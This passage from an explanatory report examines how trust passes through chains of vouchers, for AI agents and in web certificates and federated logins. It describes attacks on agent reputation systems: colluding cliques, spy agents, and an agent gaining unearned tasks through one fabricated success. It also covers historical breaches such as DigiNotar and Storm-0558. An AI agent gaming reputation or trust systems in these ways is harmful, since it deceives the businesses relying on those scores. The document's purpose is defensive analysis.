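Suppose B has followed up 18 earlier references from A and found 16 accurate and 2 wrong. Its opinion of A as an issuer is then (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If A has watched the agent process 18 invoices correctly, A's opinion of the agent is (0.9, 0, 0.1). To combine them, B multiplies A's belief and disbelief by its own belief in A, and counts everything else as uncertainty:

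- belief = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief = 0.8 × 0 = 0
- uncertainty = 1 − 0.72 − 0 = 0.28

If B disbelieves A, B is left uncertain about the agent. This is reasonable, because a worthless reference from A gives B no information about the agent, good or bad.

Now suppose B hears A's opinion through a registry. B trusts the registry as much as it trusted A, and the registry's opinion of A is the same as B's was. B's belief falls to 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576, and its uncertainty rises to 0.424. One more such intermediary would reduce belief to 0.46, although nobody in the chain has reported an error. Warnings weaken at the same rate, so C's complaint about a fraudulent supplier would also carry less weight by the time it reached B.

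A longer log from A would barely raise B's belief in the agent. If A had watched 3,000 clean invoices, its own belief would be above 0.999, but B's would still be just under 0.8, because B's belief in the agent can't exceed its belief in A. B's opinion would be about as strong as if it had watched the agent process eight invoices itself. B would gain more from checking further references by A than from receiving more of A's data.

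To turn an opinion into a probability, B adds a share of the uncertainty equal to the proportion of such agents it expects to be good enough. If B expects half to be good enough, (0.72, 0, 0.28) becomes 86%. If it expects a tenth, the result is about 75%. Researchers have also proposed other rules besides multiplication, and no benchmark exists for checking any of them against real chains of trust. B should therefore rely on the direction of these changes more than on their size.

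### Several vouchers with one source

Suppose two marketplaces each leave B with an opinion of 0.72 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.28 uncertainty. If they gathered their evidence separately, B can combine it, and its belief rises to 0.84. If both copied A's reference, B has received the same evidence twice, and its belief should stay at 0.72. If B treated ten such copies as independent, its belief would rise to 0.96.

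It can be hard to tell when one reference copies another. A marketplace that awards a "trusted" badge may not disclose whose reference it used, and Christianson observes that parties often don't want to reveal whom they trust. B should ask each voucher which log it saw, and count the logs instead of the vouchers. Separate logs can also share a weakness. If A and another customer both use the vendor's software to find errors, a mistake that the software misses will be absent from both logs, so their two references are worth more than one but less than two independent ones.

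### Ratings weighted by the raters' own scores

Large networks need a way to combine thousands of ratings from strangers. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed one for file-sharing, where some members sent out fake files. EigenTrust works as follows:

1. For each other member, a member subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero.
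2. It scales these ratings so that they add up to 1, which prevents anyone from gaining influence by handing out huge ratings.
3. A member's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own score. A rating of 0.5 from a member with a score of 0.4 adds 0.2.
4. Because every score depends on the others, the system starts with a guess and repeats the third step until the scores settle.

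Kamvar and colleagues assume that members who supply authentic files are also likely to rate others honestly. Their method therefore treats trust in a member's files (functional trust) as trust in that member's ratings of others (referral trust).

A clique can exploit trust that is passed through a third party. Suppose two honest companies, P and Q, share a network with two conspirators, X and Y, who rate only each other. Q gives its entire rating to P. P gives 90% of its rating to Q and, after X does a few good jobs, 10% to X. Each time scores are passed along in these proportions, some of the total moves from P to X and none comes back, so the conspirators eventually hold all of it.

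EigenTrust prevents this by reserving a fixed share of the total score for *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's founders. If P is pre-trusted and the reserved share is 15%, the conspirators get about 24% of the total. That is still a large share for two members whose only outside support is a tenth of P's rating. But if P stops rating X, the conspirators' score falls to zero, however highly they rate each other.

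B has to begin with somebody it trusts for reasons other than their ratings. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no *symmetric* reputation method can fully resist a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities. A symmetric method uses only the pattern of ratings, not who the members are. If an attacker copied the whole honest network under false names, the method would have to score the copies like the originals. Relying on pre-trusted members carries its own risk, because a dishonest one would corrupt everyone's scores. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) also object that EigenTrust rewards pre-trusted members and penalises the rest.

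EigenTrust did well against simple cliques in simulations. When conspirators made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Conspirators did better when some acted as spies, who supplied only good files and then gave high ratings to the conspirators sending fakes. By supplying about 500 good files, the group got others to download about 5,000 fakes, twice as many as when each conspirator sent a mixture. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007), in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, also describe EigenTrust as performing badly against spies. Spies do good work but give dishonest references, and EigenTrust can't rate the two separately. A vendor could similarly run an honest invoice agent at a loss and use its standing to recommend a crooked one.

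One remedy is to hold agents responsible for those they vouch for. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) proposes a system in which a member's bad conduct also lowers the reputation of whoever endorsed it, with smaller penalties further up the chain. In a small simulation, three members had the same 60% rate of positive ratings for their own work. The one that had endorsed a well-behaved member rose to a score of about 0.87, and the one that had endorsed a misbehaving member fell to about 0.60. Such a system would give A good reason to be careful with its references. But A's score would then combine the quality of its work with the quality of its references, and B needs to know the quality of the references specifically.

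### Limiting how far praise spreads

An agent often has little history at a particular task, so a scoring system may borrow evidence from related tasks. Xia and Wang tested this with published results for 14 agents on everyday app tasks, counting borrowed evidence at a tenth of the weight of direct evidence. They then added an attacker with a perfect record at note-taking and no record at phone tasks. The system gave it the phone tasks anyway. With no direct evidence in the average, the discount cancels out. For n perfect note-taking tasks:

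score = (0.1 × n × 1) ÷ (0.1 × n) = 1

A single fabricated success was enough for the attack to work. Restricting borrowing to agents that had already attempted the target task stopped it, though an attacker could get around this rule with some effort.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) instead filters reputation by topic each time it passes from one agent to another. Suppose there were only two topics, and an agent had a reputation of 0.9 in accounting and 0.1 in law. If it hired a second agent for legal work, it could pass on at most its 0.1 in law. TrustFlow itself represents topics with 384 numbers derived from text, so related topics overlap.

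Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow with 50 agents in eight fields and ten search queries. Before any attack, 78% of the top five results came from the right field. A pair of fake medical agents that promoted each other lowered this to 74%, while three other attacks didn't lower it. The four-point drop amounts to only two results, since ten queries with five results each give 50. The test also counted any agent from the right field as correct, regardless of quality, so a dishonest finance agent would apparently be a correct answer to a finance question. In the general ranking, however, two malicious agents came only 39th and 42nd out of 50.

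Seliuchenko acknowledges that a test with 50 agents is small, and considers attacks within one field the hardest to stop because the false interactions look legitimate. B should expect such an attack, since anyone promoting a bad invoice agent would naturally have other invoice agents vouch for it. Filtering by topic also doesn't help B tell a company that processes invoices well from one that judges invoice agents well.

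### Accepting any one of many issuers

Suppose a registry lists any agent with a reference from at least one of 150 issuers, and B accepts whatever the registry lists. Each issuer has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its signing key to an attacker. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

Over ten years, the chance that at least one of the 150 issuers fails is about 78%. An attacker who wants to forge a reference doesn't need A's key, because the key of any of the 150 will do, even an issuer B has never heard of. The lecture slide *Transitive Trust* equates the security of a network of trust with that of its weakest link. This network is less secure than its weakest link, since no single issuer has more than a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. Christianson describes the same problem in a hierarchy of certificate authorities,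 where clients end up having to trust every authority. Attackers exploited this in 2011 when they broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates.

The 14% is the chance that somebody could forge a reference, but B loses money only if the forger targets B. The issuers may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If all 150 used the same signing software, break-ins might be rarer, but a single flaw could expose every issuer.

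B could accept references only from five issuers it has vetted. This would cut the yearly chance that attackers compromise an accepted issuer to 0.5%, but it would exclude agents that worked elsewhere. B could instead require references from two issuers. The chance that attackers compromise at least two of the 150 issuers in the same year is about 1%, if the issuers are independent.

Reid and colleagues observe that cryptographic standards for such claims exist, but that no widely trusted public infrastructure yet issues and verifies them for agents. Whoever builds that infrastructure could still decide what each issuer may vouch for. If A could sign references only for agents in its own deployments, someone who stole A's key could invent a good record at A, but not at the other 149 companies.

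## How web certificate authorities were trusted, compromised and restricted

On the web, dozens of organisations called *certificate authorities* vouch for millions of websites. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank and not to someone who has diverted the connection. A certificate authority provides this evidence by signing a certificate that binds a cryptographic key to the bank's domain name. The browser is the relying party, and it has a fraction of a second to decide whether to trust the certificate.

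### What a browser checks

A browser goes through roughly these steps:

1. The site sends its certificate, which contains a domain name, a public key, a start date and an end date, a list of permitted uses and an authority's signature. The signer is usually an *intermediate authority*, and the site sends that authority's certificate too.
2. The browser follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a *root certificate* that it already trusts. Browser and operating-system makers such as Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each keep a list of these, called a root store.
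3. The browser compares the name in the certificate with the address the user asked for. A certificate for *.google.com covers every address directly under google.com.
4. It checks that today's date falls between the two dates and that the permitted uses include identifying a website.
5. It may check for revocation, either in a list of withdrawn certificates or by asking the authority's status service, which can answer "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
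6. The site proves that it holds the private key that matches the public one.

The second step does not tie a domain to a particular authority. A Dutch authority could sign a certificate for a Japanese bank that has never heard of the authority, and the browser would accept the certificate. *Operation Black Tulip*, a 2011 paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities on a browser's list at about 600 and called each one a single point of failure. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* points out that a connection relying on a wrongly issued certificate can still be perfectly encrypted even though it leads to the wrong server.

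Even a correct certificate, like an agent's key, doesn't show that its holder behaves well. A fraudster who registers a domain for a fake shop can get a valid certificate for it, because the fraudster controls the domain.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. In 2011 an intruder used it to forge certificates for Google and many others. J.R. Prins, the head of the security company Fox-IT, led the first investigation. The dates below come from his report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), and from the final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

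- 17 June: the intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers.
- 1 July: the intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the servers for signing certificates.
- 10 July: the intruder forges the first certificates, including one for *.google.com that is valid for two years.
- 19 July: a routine check reveals 128 forged certificates, and DigiNotar revokes them. The check had been out of order until that day.
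- 20 to 27 July: DigiNotar finds and revokes another 204, and hires a security firm to investigate. It does not warn the public.
- 4 August: use of the forged Google certificate rises sharply, almost entirely in Iran.
- 28 August: a Gmail user in Iran asks on a Google forum about a warning in his browser.
- 29 August: DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate.
- 3 September: the Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that have not yet done so follow.
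- 20 September: a court declares DigiNotar bankrupt.

The attackers diverted people trying to reach Google's services to their own servers, probably by planting false entries in the systems that translate domain names into network addresses. Most browsers would have accepted the forged certificate without a warning. The attackers could read email and copy the login cookies that keep a user signed in, which would have let them into the same accounts later. Chrome detected the forgery only because it had an extra rule for Google's own domains.

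Under the standard of the time, a certificate status service normally returned "good" unless the authority had revoked the certificate. DigiNotar had not revoked the forged Google certificate because it had no record of it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 654,313 "good" responses for it from DigiNotar's status service. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service to return "revoked" for any certificate missing from its records.

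The two reports differ on several figures. Prins counted 531 forged certificates and saw no sign of more. Hoogstraaten and colleagues kept the figure but called the list non-exhaustive, because investigators had recognised forgeries by their unusual names and could have missed any with ordinary ones. The interim report counted around 300,000 network addresses that sent queries about the Google certificate, over 99% of them Iranian. The final report gives 298,140 addresses and an Iranian share of 95%. The difference in the Iranian share matters little, because in both reports most of the foreign addresses in a sample belonged to relays and proxies, which Iranians may have been using to avoid censorship. The number of addresses also differs from the number of people affected, since people can share an address or use several. One passage of the interim report dates DigiNotar's revocation of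 the Google certificate to 29 July. This seems to be a slip, since the same report's account of the server logs gives 29 August.

DigiNotar could not fix the problem by revoking individual forgeries. The intruder had full control of all eight signing servers, which also stored the logs, and had tampered with some of the logs, so a log with no sign of forgery was not evidence that none had occurred. The software might also have produced forgeries with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine certificates, so that revoking one would have revoked the other. Browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, including certificates that Dutch ministries, lawyers and notaries relied on.

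ENISA notes that an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year against a European standard for certificate authorities. Fox-IT nevertheless found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, and one weak password that gave access to every signing server. Browser makers had accepted the auditor's opinion of DigiNotar, much as company B might accept a marketplace's opinion of company A, but they learned little from it about the security of the servers.

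### Comodo, Symantec and the usual causes of failure

A few months earlier, in March 2011, an attacker had obtained nine fraudulent certificates through an Italian reseller of Comodo, according to Bassill's *DigiNotar*. Fox-IT found the same signature phrase in scripts from this attack and the one on DigiNotar. Browser makers continued to trust Comodo, which had roughly a quarter of the world market. ENISA observed that an authority of that size might be too large to remove. Size may not have been the only reason, since browser makers could block Comodo's nine known certificates individually but couldn't do the same with an unknown number from DigiNotar. Comodo's certificate business now trades as Sectigo.

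*A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, describes chronic bad practice among the brands Symantec owned, which included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Although Symantec was a large certificate authority, it had to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017, and the major root stores stopped trusting its old roots.

Break-ins like DigiNotar's are a small part of the record. Serrano and colleagues went through more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and confirmed 379 incidents up to February 2019. They sorted these by cause:

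| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 91 | 24% |
| Misreading or not knowing a rule | 69 | 18% |
| Business decisions, including tests | 52 | 14% |
| Human error | 37 | 10% |
| Faulty internal procedures | 29 | 8% |
| Poor checks on applicants | 24 | 6% |
| Poor security | 15 | 4% |

The rest had other causes or no recorded cause. Most incidents were minor, and the most common type was a certificate with a field filled in incorrectly. The incidents caused by business decisions are more worrying, because the authorities usually knowingly broke the rules. Some authorities backdated certificates to evade a ban on an outdated algorithm, and some charged customers to revoke certificates whose keys were no longer safe. Another 25 incidents involved audit reports that were wrong, misleading, late or missing.

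These incident counts are a poor basis for ranking authorities. DigiCert had the most, with 60, but that total includes incidents at other companies whose certificates led up to its roots, and DigiCert itself was the source of only 12. It also reported 22 of the 60 itself, more than any other authority. Across the study, authorities reported only about 18% of incidents themselves, and 59 of the 77 root authorities and auditors never reported one. A low count could therefore mean either that an authority was careful or that it did not report its incidents.

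Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) now requires authorities that want Chrome's trust to disclose incidents publicly, whatever they think of the impact. Some of the resulting reports describe very small failures. In August 2026, for example, *Let's Encrypt* (aaron, 2026) reported that Let's Encrypt, a large authority, had missed a June deadline for adding a statement of compliance to its own policy document.

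### Public logs

For seven weeks, nobody but the attackers could have known that DigiNotar had signed a certificate for Google. *Certificate Transparency* addresses this secrecy with public logs. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to a log, whose operator returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects public website certificates that lack these timestamps. Anyone can read the logs, so domain owners can watch for certificates they didn't request.

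If this system had been in place on 10 July, Chrome would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's certificate unless it was logged, and logging it could have alerted Google within about a day. The log would also have kept a record of the forgeries that the intruder couldn't delete through access to DigiNotar's servers. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome's policy has required authorities to log a draft of every certificate before issuing it. Previously, the policy only recommended logging within 24 hours.

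Logs can also reveal careless mistakes. Serrano and colleagues think the logs are one reason authorities report certificate fields they have filled in badly, since an outsider could find the mistake first with freely available programs that check certificates for errors.

But a log doesn't stop anyone from issuing a forged certificate, which keeps working until somebody notices it and acts. A small company that never checks the logs gains little from them. Researchers cited by Serrano and colleagues have also raised a privacy problem, because the logs reveal the names of a company's internal or unannounced sites. Ristić (2025), in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, calls Certificate Transparency a tremendous success but points out that the requirement comes from browser makers. Mail servers and other programs may accept unlogged certificates, which he expects criminals to seek out.

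### Limits on which names an authority may sign

Few authorities need the power to vouch for every domain. Microsoft restricts government authorities to government domains and their own country's domains. Serrano and colleagues did not find this rule in the Apple, Google or Mozilla programmes. An authority can also list permitted names in an intermediate's certificate, so that browsers reject any certificate the intermediate signs for other names.

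A limit of this kind would have worked well against the DigiNotar intruder. None of the domain names on Fox-IT's list of forgeries ends in .nl, the Dutch national domain. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar's signature only for .nl names, they would have rejected every forged website certificate on the list, including those for Google. The intruder could still have impersonated Dutch ministries and banks.

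Name limits have a commercial drawback. Dutch companies also own .com domains, and a large authority sells certificates to customers everywhere, so there is no obvious set of names to limit it to. Name limits therefore suit small and national authorities best, and the largest ones can still issue certificates for almost any domain.

Google is also reducing the number of roots Chrome trusts. From September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two from each owner, not counting those it is already phasing out. Attackers will have fewer keys to steal, but any one of them could still be used to sign certificates for almost any name.

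### Restrictions that domain owners set

A domain's owner can list the authorities it uses in a domain name system record known as CAA. Every authority must check this record before issuing a certificate for that domain. This guards against mistakes by honest authorities, such as issuing a certificate to an impostor when the real owner always buys from a competitor.

The check offers little protection against a dishonest or hacked authority, because the authority itself performs it. The DigiNotar intruder, who controlled the signing servers, could have skipped it. Even honest authorities make mistakes. Serrano and colleagues found 14 cases in which authorities issued certificates despite failing this check or performing it incorrectly, and traced 9 of them to software bugs.

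Chrome's extra rule for Google's domains, called *pinning*, was stronger because the browser enforced it. Chrome had a list of the authorities Google used and rejected certificates for Google's domains from any other authority, even one whose root it trusted. Google could build this rule into Chrome because it makes both the browser and the websites, but a small bank would have to get its list to every browser in advance and keep it up to date. If the bank changed authorities and forgot to update the list, it could lock out its own customers.

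### Shorter lifetimes

Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate that becomes untrustworthy before it expires, but browsers often ignore revocations, according to DigiCert's account of a 2025 vote by the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules. If a browser can't reach the service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked, it may load the page anyway. An attacker who can divert a connection to a bank may also be able to block the browser's request to that service.

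The forum therefore voted to make certificates expire sooner. The first reduction took effect on 15 March 2026, when the maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200. DigiCert lists the dates of the later reductions. The last column of this table applies each limit to the Google certificate that the intruder forged on 10 July 2011, which actually had an end date in July 2013:

| Maximum lifetime | Applies to certificates issued | Forged certificate would have expired |
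|---|---|---|
| 398 days | before 15 March 2026 | 11 August 2012 |
| 200 days | from 15 March 2026 | 26 January 2012 |
| 100 days | from 15 March 2027 | 18 October 2011 |
| 47 days | from 15 March 2029 | 26 August 2011 |

Only the 47-day limit would have ended the attack before DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, and only by three days. By then, mass use had lasted three weeks. Since 2023, the forum's rules have also allowed certificates that last at most seven days and need no revocation service. The intruder's last known forgery dates from 20 July, so a seven-day certificate would have expired before mass use began. However, an intruder who expected this could have attacked sooner.

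Unlike revocation, expiry helps even when nobody has noticed a problem. But expiry doesn't help while an attacker still controls the authority and can sign a replacement. Frequent expiry also creates work, since a company that renewed a certificate once a year will have to renew it about eight times a year, and a forgotten renewal takes the site down. For this reason, Chrome's policy will require every authority to support automatic issuance and renewal from March 2027.

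Browser makers are still trying to make revocation work. Mozilla (2026) wants authorities to separate urgent revocations, such as those for stolen keys, from routine ones, such as replacing an old certificate. Firefox could then keep a smaller, fresher list of the urgent ones and check it without contacting the authority.

Google applies similar reasoning to root certificates. Chrome is removing roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, in yearly stages that began in April 2025, and new applicants must have created their keys within the past five years. An older root has a longer history of use, but there has been more time for its key to leak, and its owner may have created the key under weaker rules.

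### Removing an issuer because of its record

Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, lost its place on the root lists because of how it had behaved, rather than after a catastrophe like DigiNotar's. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and no measurable progress after publicly reported incidents. According to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, Entrust's chief executive replied that the events behind the decision had "no security implications". He may have been right about those events, but Google argued that an authority that keeps breaking small rules without fixing the causes is too great a risk in a role where one large failure affects everyone.

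Entrust once looked like one of the better authorities. In the study by Serrano and colleagues, which ended in early 2019, it had reported six of its eight incidents itself, one of the highest proportions of any authority. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces the company's persistent problems back to 2020. Its earlier record of self-reporting would therefore have been a poor guide to its conduct by the time Google removed it, five years after the study ended.

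Google let Entrust's existing certificates keep working until they expired. Chrome checks the earliest log timestamp in each certificate and warns the user if it is later than 11 November 2024. DigiCert reports that Apple and Mozilla chose their own cut-off dates later that month. A company that still trusted Entrust could override Chrome's decision on its own computers.

The cut-off depends on timestamps from the public logs. An authority writes the dates in its own certificates and could backdate them, as some did to evade the ban on the outdated algorithm. A log timestamp is harder to backdate because a separate operator signs it.

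This approach gives customers time to move, which makes it easier to remove a large authority, but it also leaves a long period of exposure. Google announced its decision in June 2024, and at the maximum lifetime of 398 days, the last Entrust certificates to meet the cut-off could have worked in Chrome until December 2025. Lifetimes of 47 days will shorten such periods considerably. A cut-off date is also suitable only when the older certificates are probably sound. DigiNotar's older certificates included the forgeries, so a cut-off date would have been useless there.

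Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom, of Taiwan, and Netlock, of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken commitments, and did not suggest that anyone had forged a certificate. Google announced the removal on 30 May and set the cut-off at 31 July. Customers with certificates issued before the cut-off didn't need to act until those expired.

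An authority can't pass its standing on to a buyer, either. Under Chrome's policy, authorities must not "assume trust is transferable". Where the law permits, they must give Google at least 30 days' notice of a sale, and Google may make them apply again. Sectigo now holds some of Entrust's old roots, and *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, an announcement about Mozilla's root store, lists two of them as due to lose their website trust.

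The ability to remove authorities gives a few browser makers great power over them. Google reserves the right to act at its sole discretion, and it also runs an authority, so it judges its competitors. Serrano and colleagues warn of such conflicts of interest. Public incident reports provide some protection because outsiders can read the evidence Google cites.

### Roots that vouch for one thing only

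Until recently, one root could support certificates for several purposes, such as identifying a website, identifying one server to another, signing email or signing software. Each certificate lists its permitted uses, but the list does not help if a program misreads it or if a flaw in one use lets an attacker compromise another.

Ristić gives the example of Flame, malware that came to light in 2012. Its makers exploited an outdated algorithm in certificates for Microsoft's Terminal Services, a system for using a computer remotely, to create a certificate that could sign fake Windows updates. The attack was possible only because remote access and Windows updates depended on the same hierarchy of certificates. Someone who trusted Microsoft's certificates for remote access was unknowingly trusting the same system to approve software.

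In February 2025, Google adopted a rule that Chrome's root store would accept only certificate hierarchies that identify web servers. An authority's good standing in signing email or software would no longer allow it to vouch for websites, and it would need a separate root for each purpose. In effect, the rule bars even a single company from carrying trust from one purpose to another.

The deadline was 15 June 2026, but the February 2026 version of Google's policy split the change into two steps. Intermediate authorities disclosed from 15 June onwards may identify only web servers, while older ones may also identify clients, meaning the programs or users that connect to a server. Websites' own certificates may also identify clients until 15 March 2027. The ban on mixing websites with email or software therefore took effect in June, but the ban on mixing servers with clients is not yet complete.

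Google enforced the June rule. On 10 July it told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, that its root violated the rule, according to clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*. Seven intermediates under that root lacked the required restriction or had other purposes, such as timestamping documents. None of the seven had ever issued a website certificate, but Google objected to the mixture without waiting for misuse. It set a cut-off of 30 September and again exempted older certificates. Firmaprofesional had twice confirmed to Google that it had read the policy and intended to comply, but it had never revised its migration plan to meet the deadline. It accepted the decision, and by the end of August it was issuing its customers' website certificates through DigiCert.

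Larger authorities were also dividing up their roots. Sectigo's *Changes to Root CA hierarchies and trust status* gives 15 June 2026 as the Chrome cut-off for one old Comodo root. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* announced that Chrome would drop three DigiCert roots on 1 July, but that software-signing certificates from those roots would be unaffected. Mozilla's plans for April included ending trust in several Google and Amazon roots for email and in another Google root for websites.

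The change means that companies that used website certificates to identify one server to another need certificates from a different hierarchy. Ristić mentions that this affects Microsoft Teams and some of Zoom's customers. He worries that new hierarchies outside the browser makers' control may not use public logs. Separating the purposes could therefore make websites safer but leave some other connections less protected than before.

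Google does give some credit for work in another role. Google (2026) plans a separate root store for a new kind of certificate that can resist attacks by quantum computers. In early 2027, it intends to invite companies that run Certificate Transparency logs to help launch the first public certificates of this kind. To qualify, a company must have had at least one log that Chrome considered usable before 1 February 2026. Google's reasons are that these companies have shown they can run a demanding public service reliably, and that the new certificates use very similar technology to the logs. Other authorities will have to meet entry requirements that Google has yet to finalise.

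## How organisations accept each other's logins, and how that has failed

A browser uses a certificate to check which website it has reached, but B needs to know which person or program is asking to use its ledger. If the invoice agent runs on the vendor's servers, B could create a separate account and password for it and for every other outside user. Under *federation*, B instead accepts a signed message from the vendor, called a *token*, that identifies the agent. Many employees use federation when they open outside services with their company login.

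### What B checks

A federated login takes roughly five steps:

1. B agrees in advance to accept the vendor's logins. It records the vendor's public key and decides what the vendor's agent may do in the ledger.
2. The agent asks for access, and B refers it to the vendor's login service, the *identity provider*.
3. The identity provider authenticates the agent, for instance by making it prove that it holds a secret key. A person might enter a password and approve a prompt on a phone.
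4. The identity provider signs a token and sends it to B, often through the agent.
5. B checks the token and opens a session with the permissions it has set for that agent.

The token has several fields, and B has to check each of them:

| Field | Example | B's check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The vendor's login service | B accepts this issuer for this kind of account |
| Subject | Invoice agent 12 | B has set permissions for this agent |
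| Audience | B's ledger | The token is meant for B |
| Expiry | 10:15 today | That time hasn't passed |
| Signature | A long number | It matches the issuer's public key |

A receives tokens from the same agent every day, so without the audience check, a dishonest clerk at A could present one of them to B and pose as the agent.

A valid token is evidence that the vendor authenticated invoice agent 12 a few minutes ago. It contains no information about how well the agent reads invoices, and usually none about which model or instructions the agent uses. B also cannot tell from the token whether an intruder has since taken control of the agent.

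B, the relying party, doesn't see the authentication either. NIST's *Federation Assurance Level (FAL)*, a chapter of the US guidelines SP 800-63C-4, notes that the relying party therefore can't determine how strong the authentication was. The issuer has to supply that information, in the token or in the agreement between the two organisations. If the issuer makes no claim, the relying party may not assume even the lowest level.

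### A forger inside the issuer: SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 organisations received the altered updates, and the attackers exploited their access at far fewer, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

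In some of these networks, the attackers obtained the key that the organisation's login server used to sign assertions, an older standard's equivalent of tokens. They could then forge an assertion that any employee they chose had just logged in. Microsoft's cloud services trusted the organisation's login server, so they accepted the forgeries.

Every check in the table would have succeeded. The signature matched, the issuer was correct, and the attackers could fill in the audience and expiry themselves. If the organisation required staff to confirm logins on a phone, the attackers could include a false record of that confirmation in the forged assertion. The services that received these assertions could not detect from them that nobody had logged in.

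However, each stolen key was of limited use, because a service normally accepts an organisation's assertions only for that organisation's accounts. The intruder at DigiNotar, by contrast, could sign certificates for almost any website.

### No check on what the key was for: Storm-0558

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a single stolen Microsoft key to sign its own tokens and read email in accounts at many organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage.

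The key belonged to Microsoft's login system for consumers. It should not have opened the mail of companies and government departments, which use a separate login system with its own keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In 2018 the company began publishing the public keys of both systems at one address, for programs that served both kinds of customer. Microsoft told developers in its documentation to check which keys were valid for which accounts, but the code library it supplied checked only signatures. When the developers of the mail service adopted the common address in 2022, they assumed that the library did all the necessary checks. As a result, the mail service accepted tokens signed with a consumer key as valid for government mailboxes.

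The key was also far too old, since Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell staff the age of its active consumer keys.

The intruders got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, when it noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day it saw several alerts from a rule it had built on a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided that log only with a premium licence, which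 the British victims didn't have.

Microsoft's customers also depended on the company to explain what had gone wrong. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board objected that customers needed the truth to judge their own risk, because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't know whether it has fixed the weakness. By the end of the inquiry, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still couldn't say how the theft happened. B would face the same difficulty after a break-in at the vendor's login service, since the vendor would hold most of the evidence.

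### No check on which customer: the actor tokens

Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations, keeps each customer's users in a separate directory called a *tenant*. In July 2025, a security researcher found that a token from one tenant could give access to others. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's own account, describes two causes. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when communicating with each other, and an old interface for managing directories did not properly check which tenant such a token came from. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-55241.

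The researcher could have used a token from a test tenant to act as any user in almost any other organisation's tenant, including administrators, who can reach an organisation's email, files and cloud servers. The only tenants probably out of reach were those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

Customers could not have defended themselves, because the tokens bypassed their login rules and nobody could revoke one during the 24 hours it was valid. Microsoft's systems didn't log the creation of these tokens. An intruder could have read a customer's directory through the old interface without leaving a trace, although changes to the directory usually appeared in the customer's logs.

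The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers' own logs would not have recorded most such activity, so how far this finding should reassure them depends on what Microsoft's records covered.

The flaw resembles the one that Storm-0558 exploited. In both cases, a Microsoft service accepted a genuine signature without checking whether the signer had authority over the account.

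### A genuine token in the wrong hands: Salesloft Drift

Besides tokens that identify a user, programs hold tokens that represent permission. When a company connects an app to its customer database, the database service gives the app an *access token*, usually under a standard called OAuth. The app presents this token whenever it fetches data. It often also receives a longer-lived *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the company again. An invoice agent with permanent access to B's mailbox and ledger would probably hold such tokens. Most of them are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who presents them.

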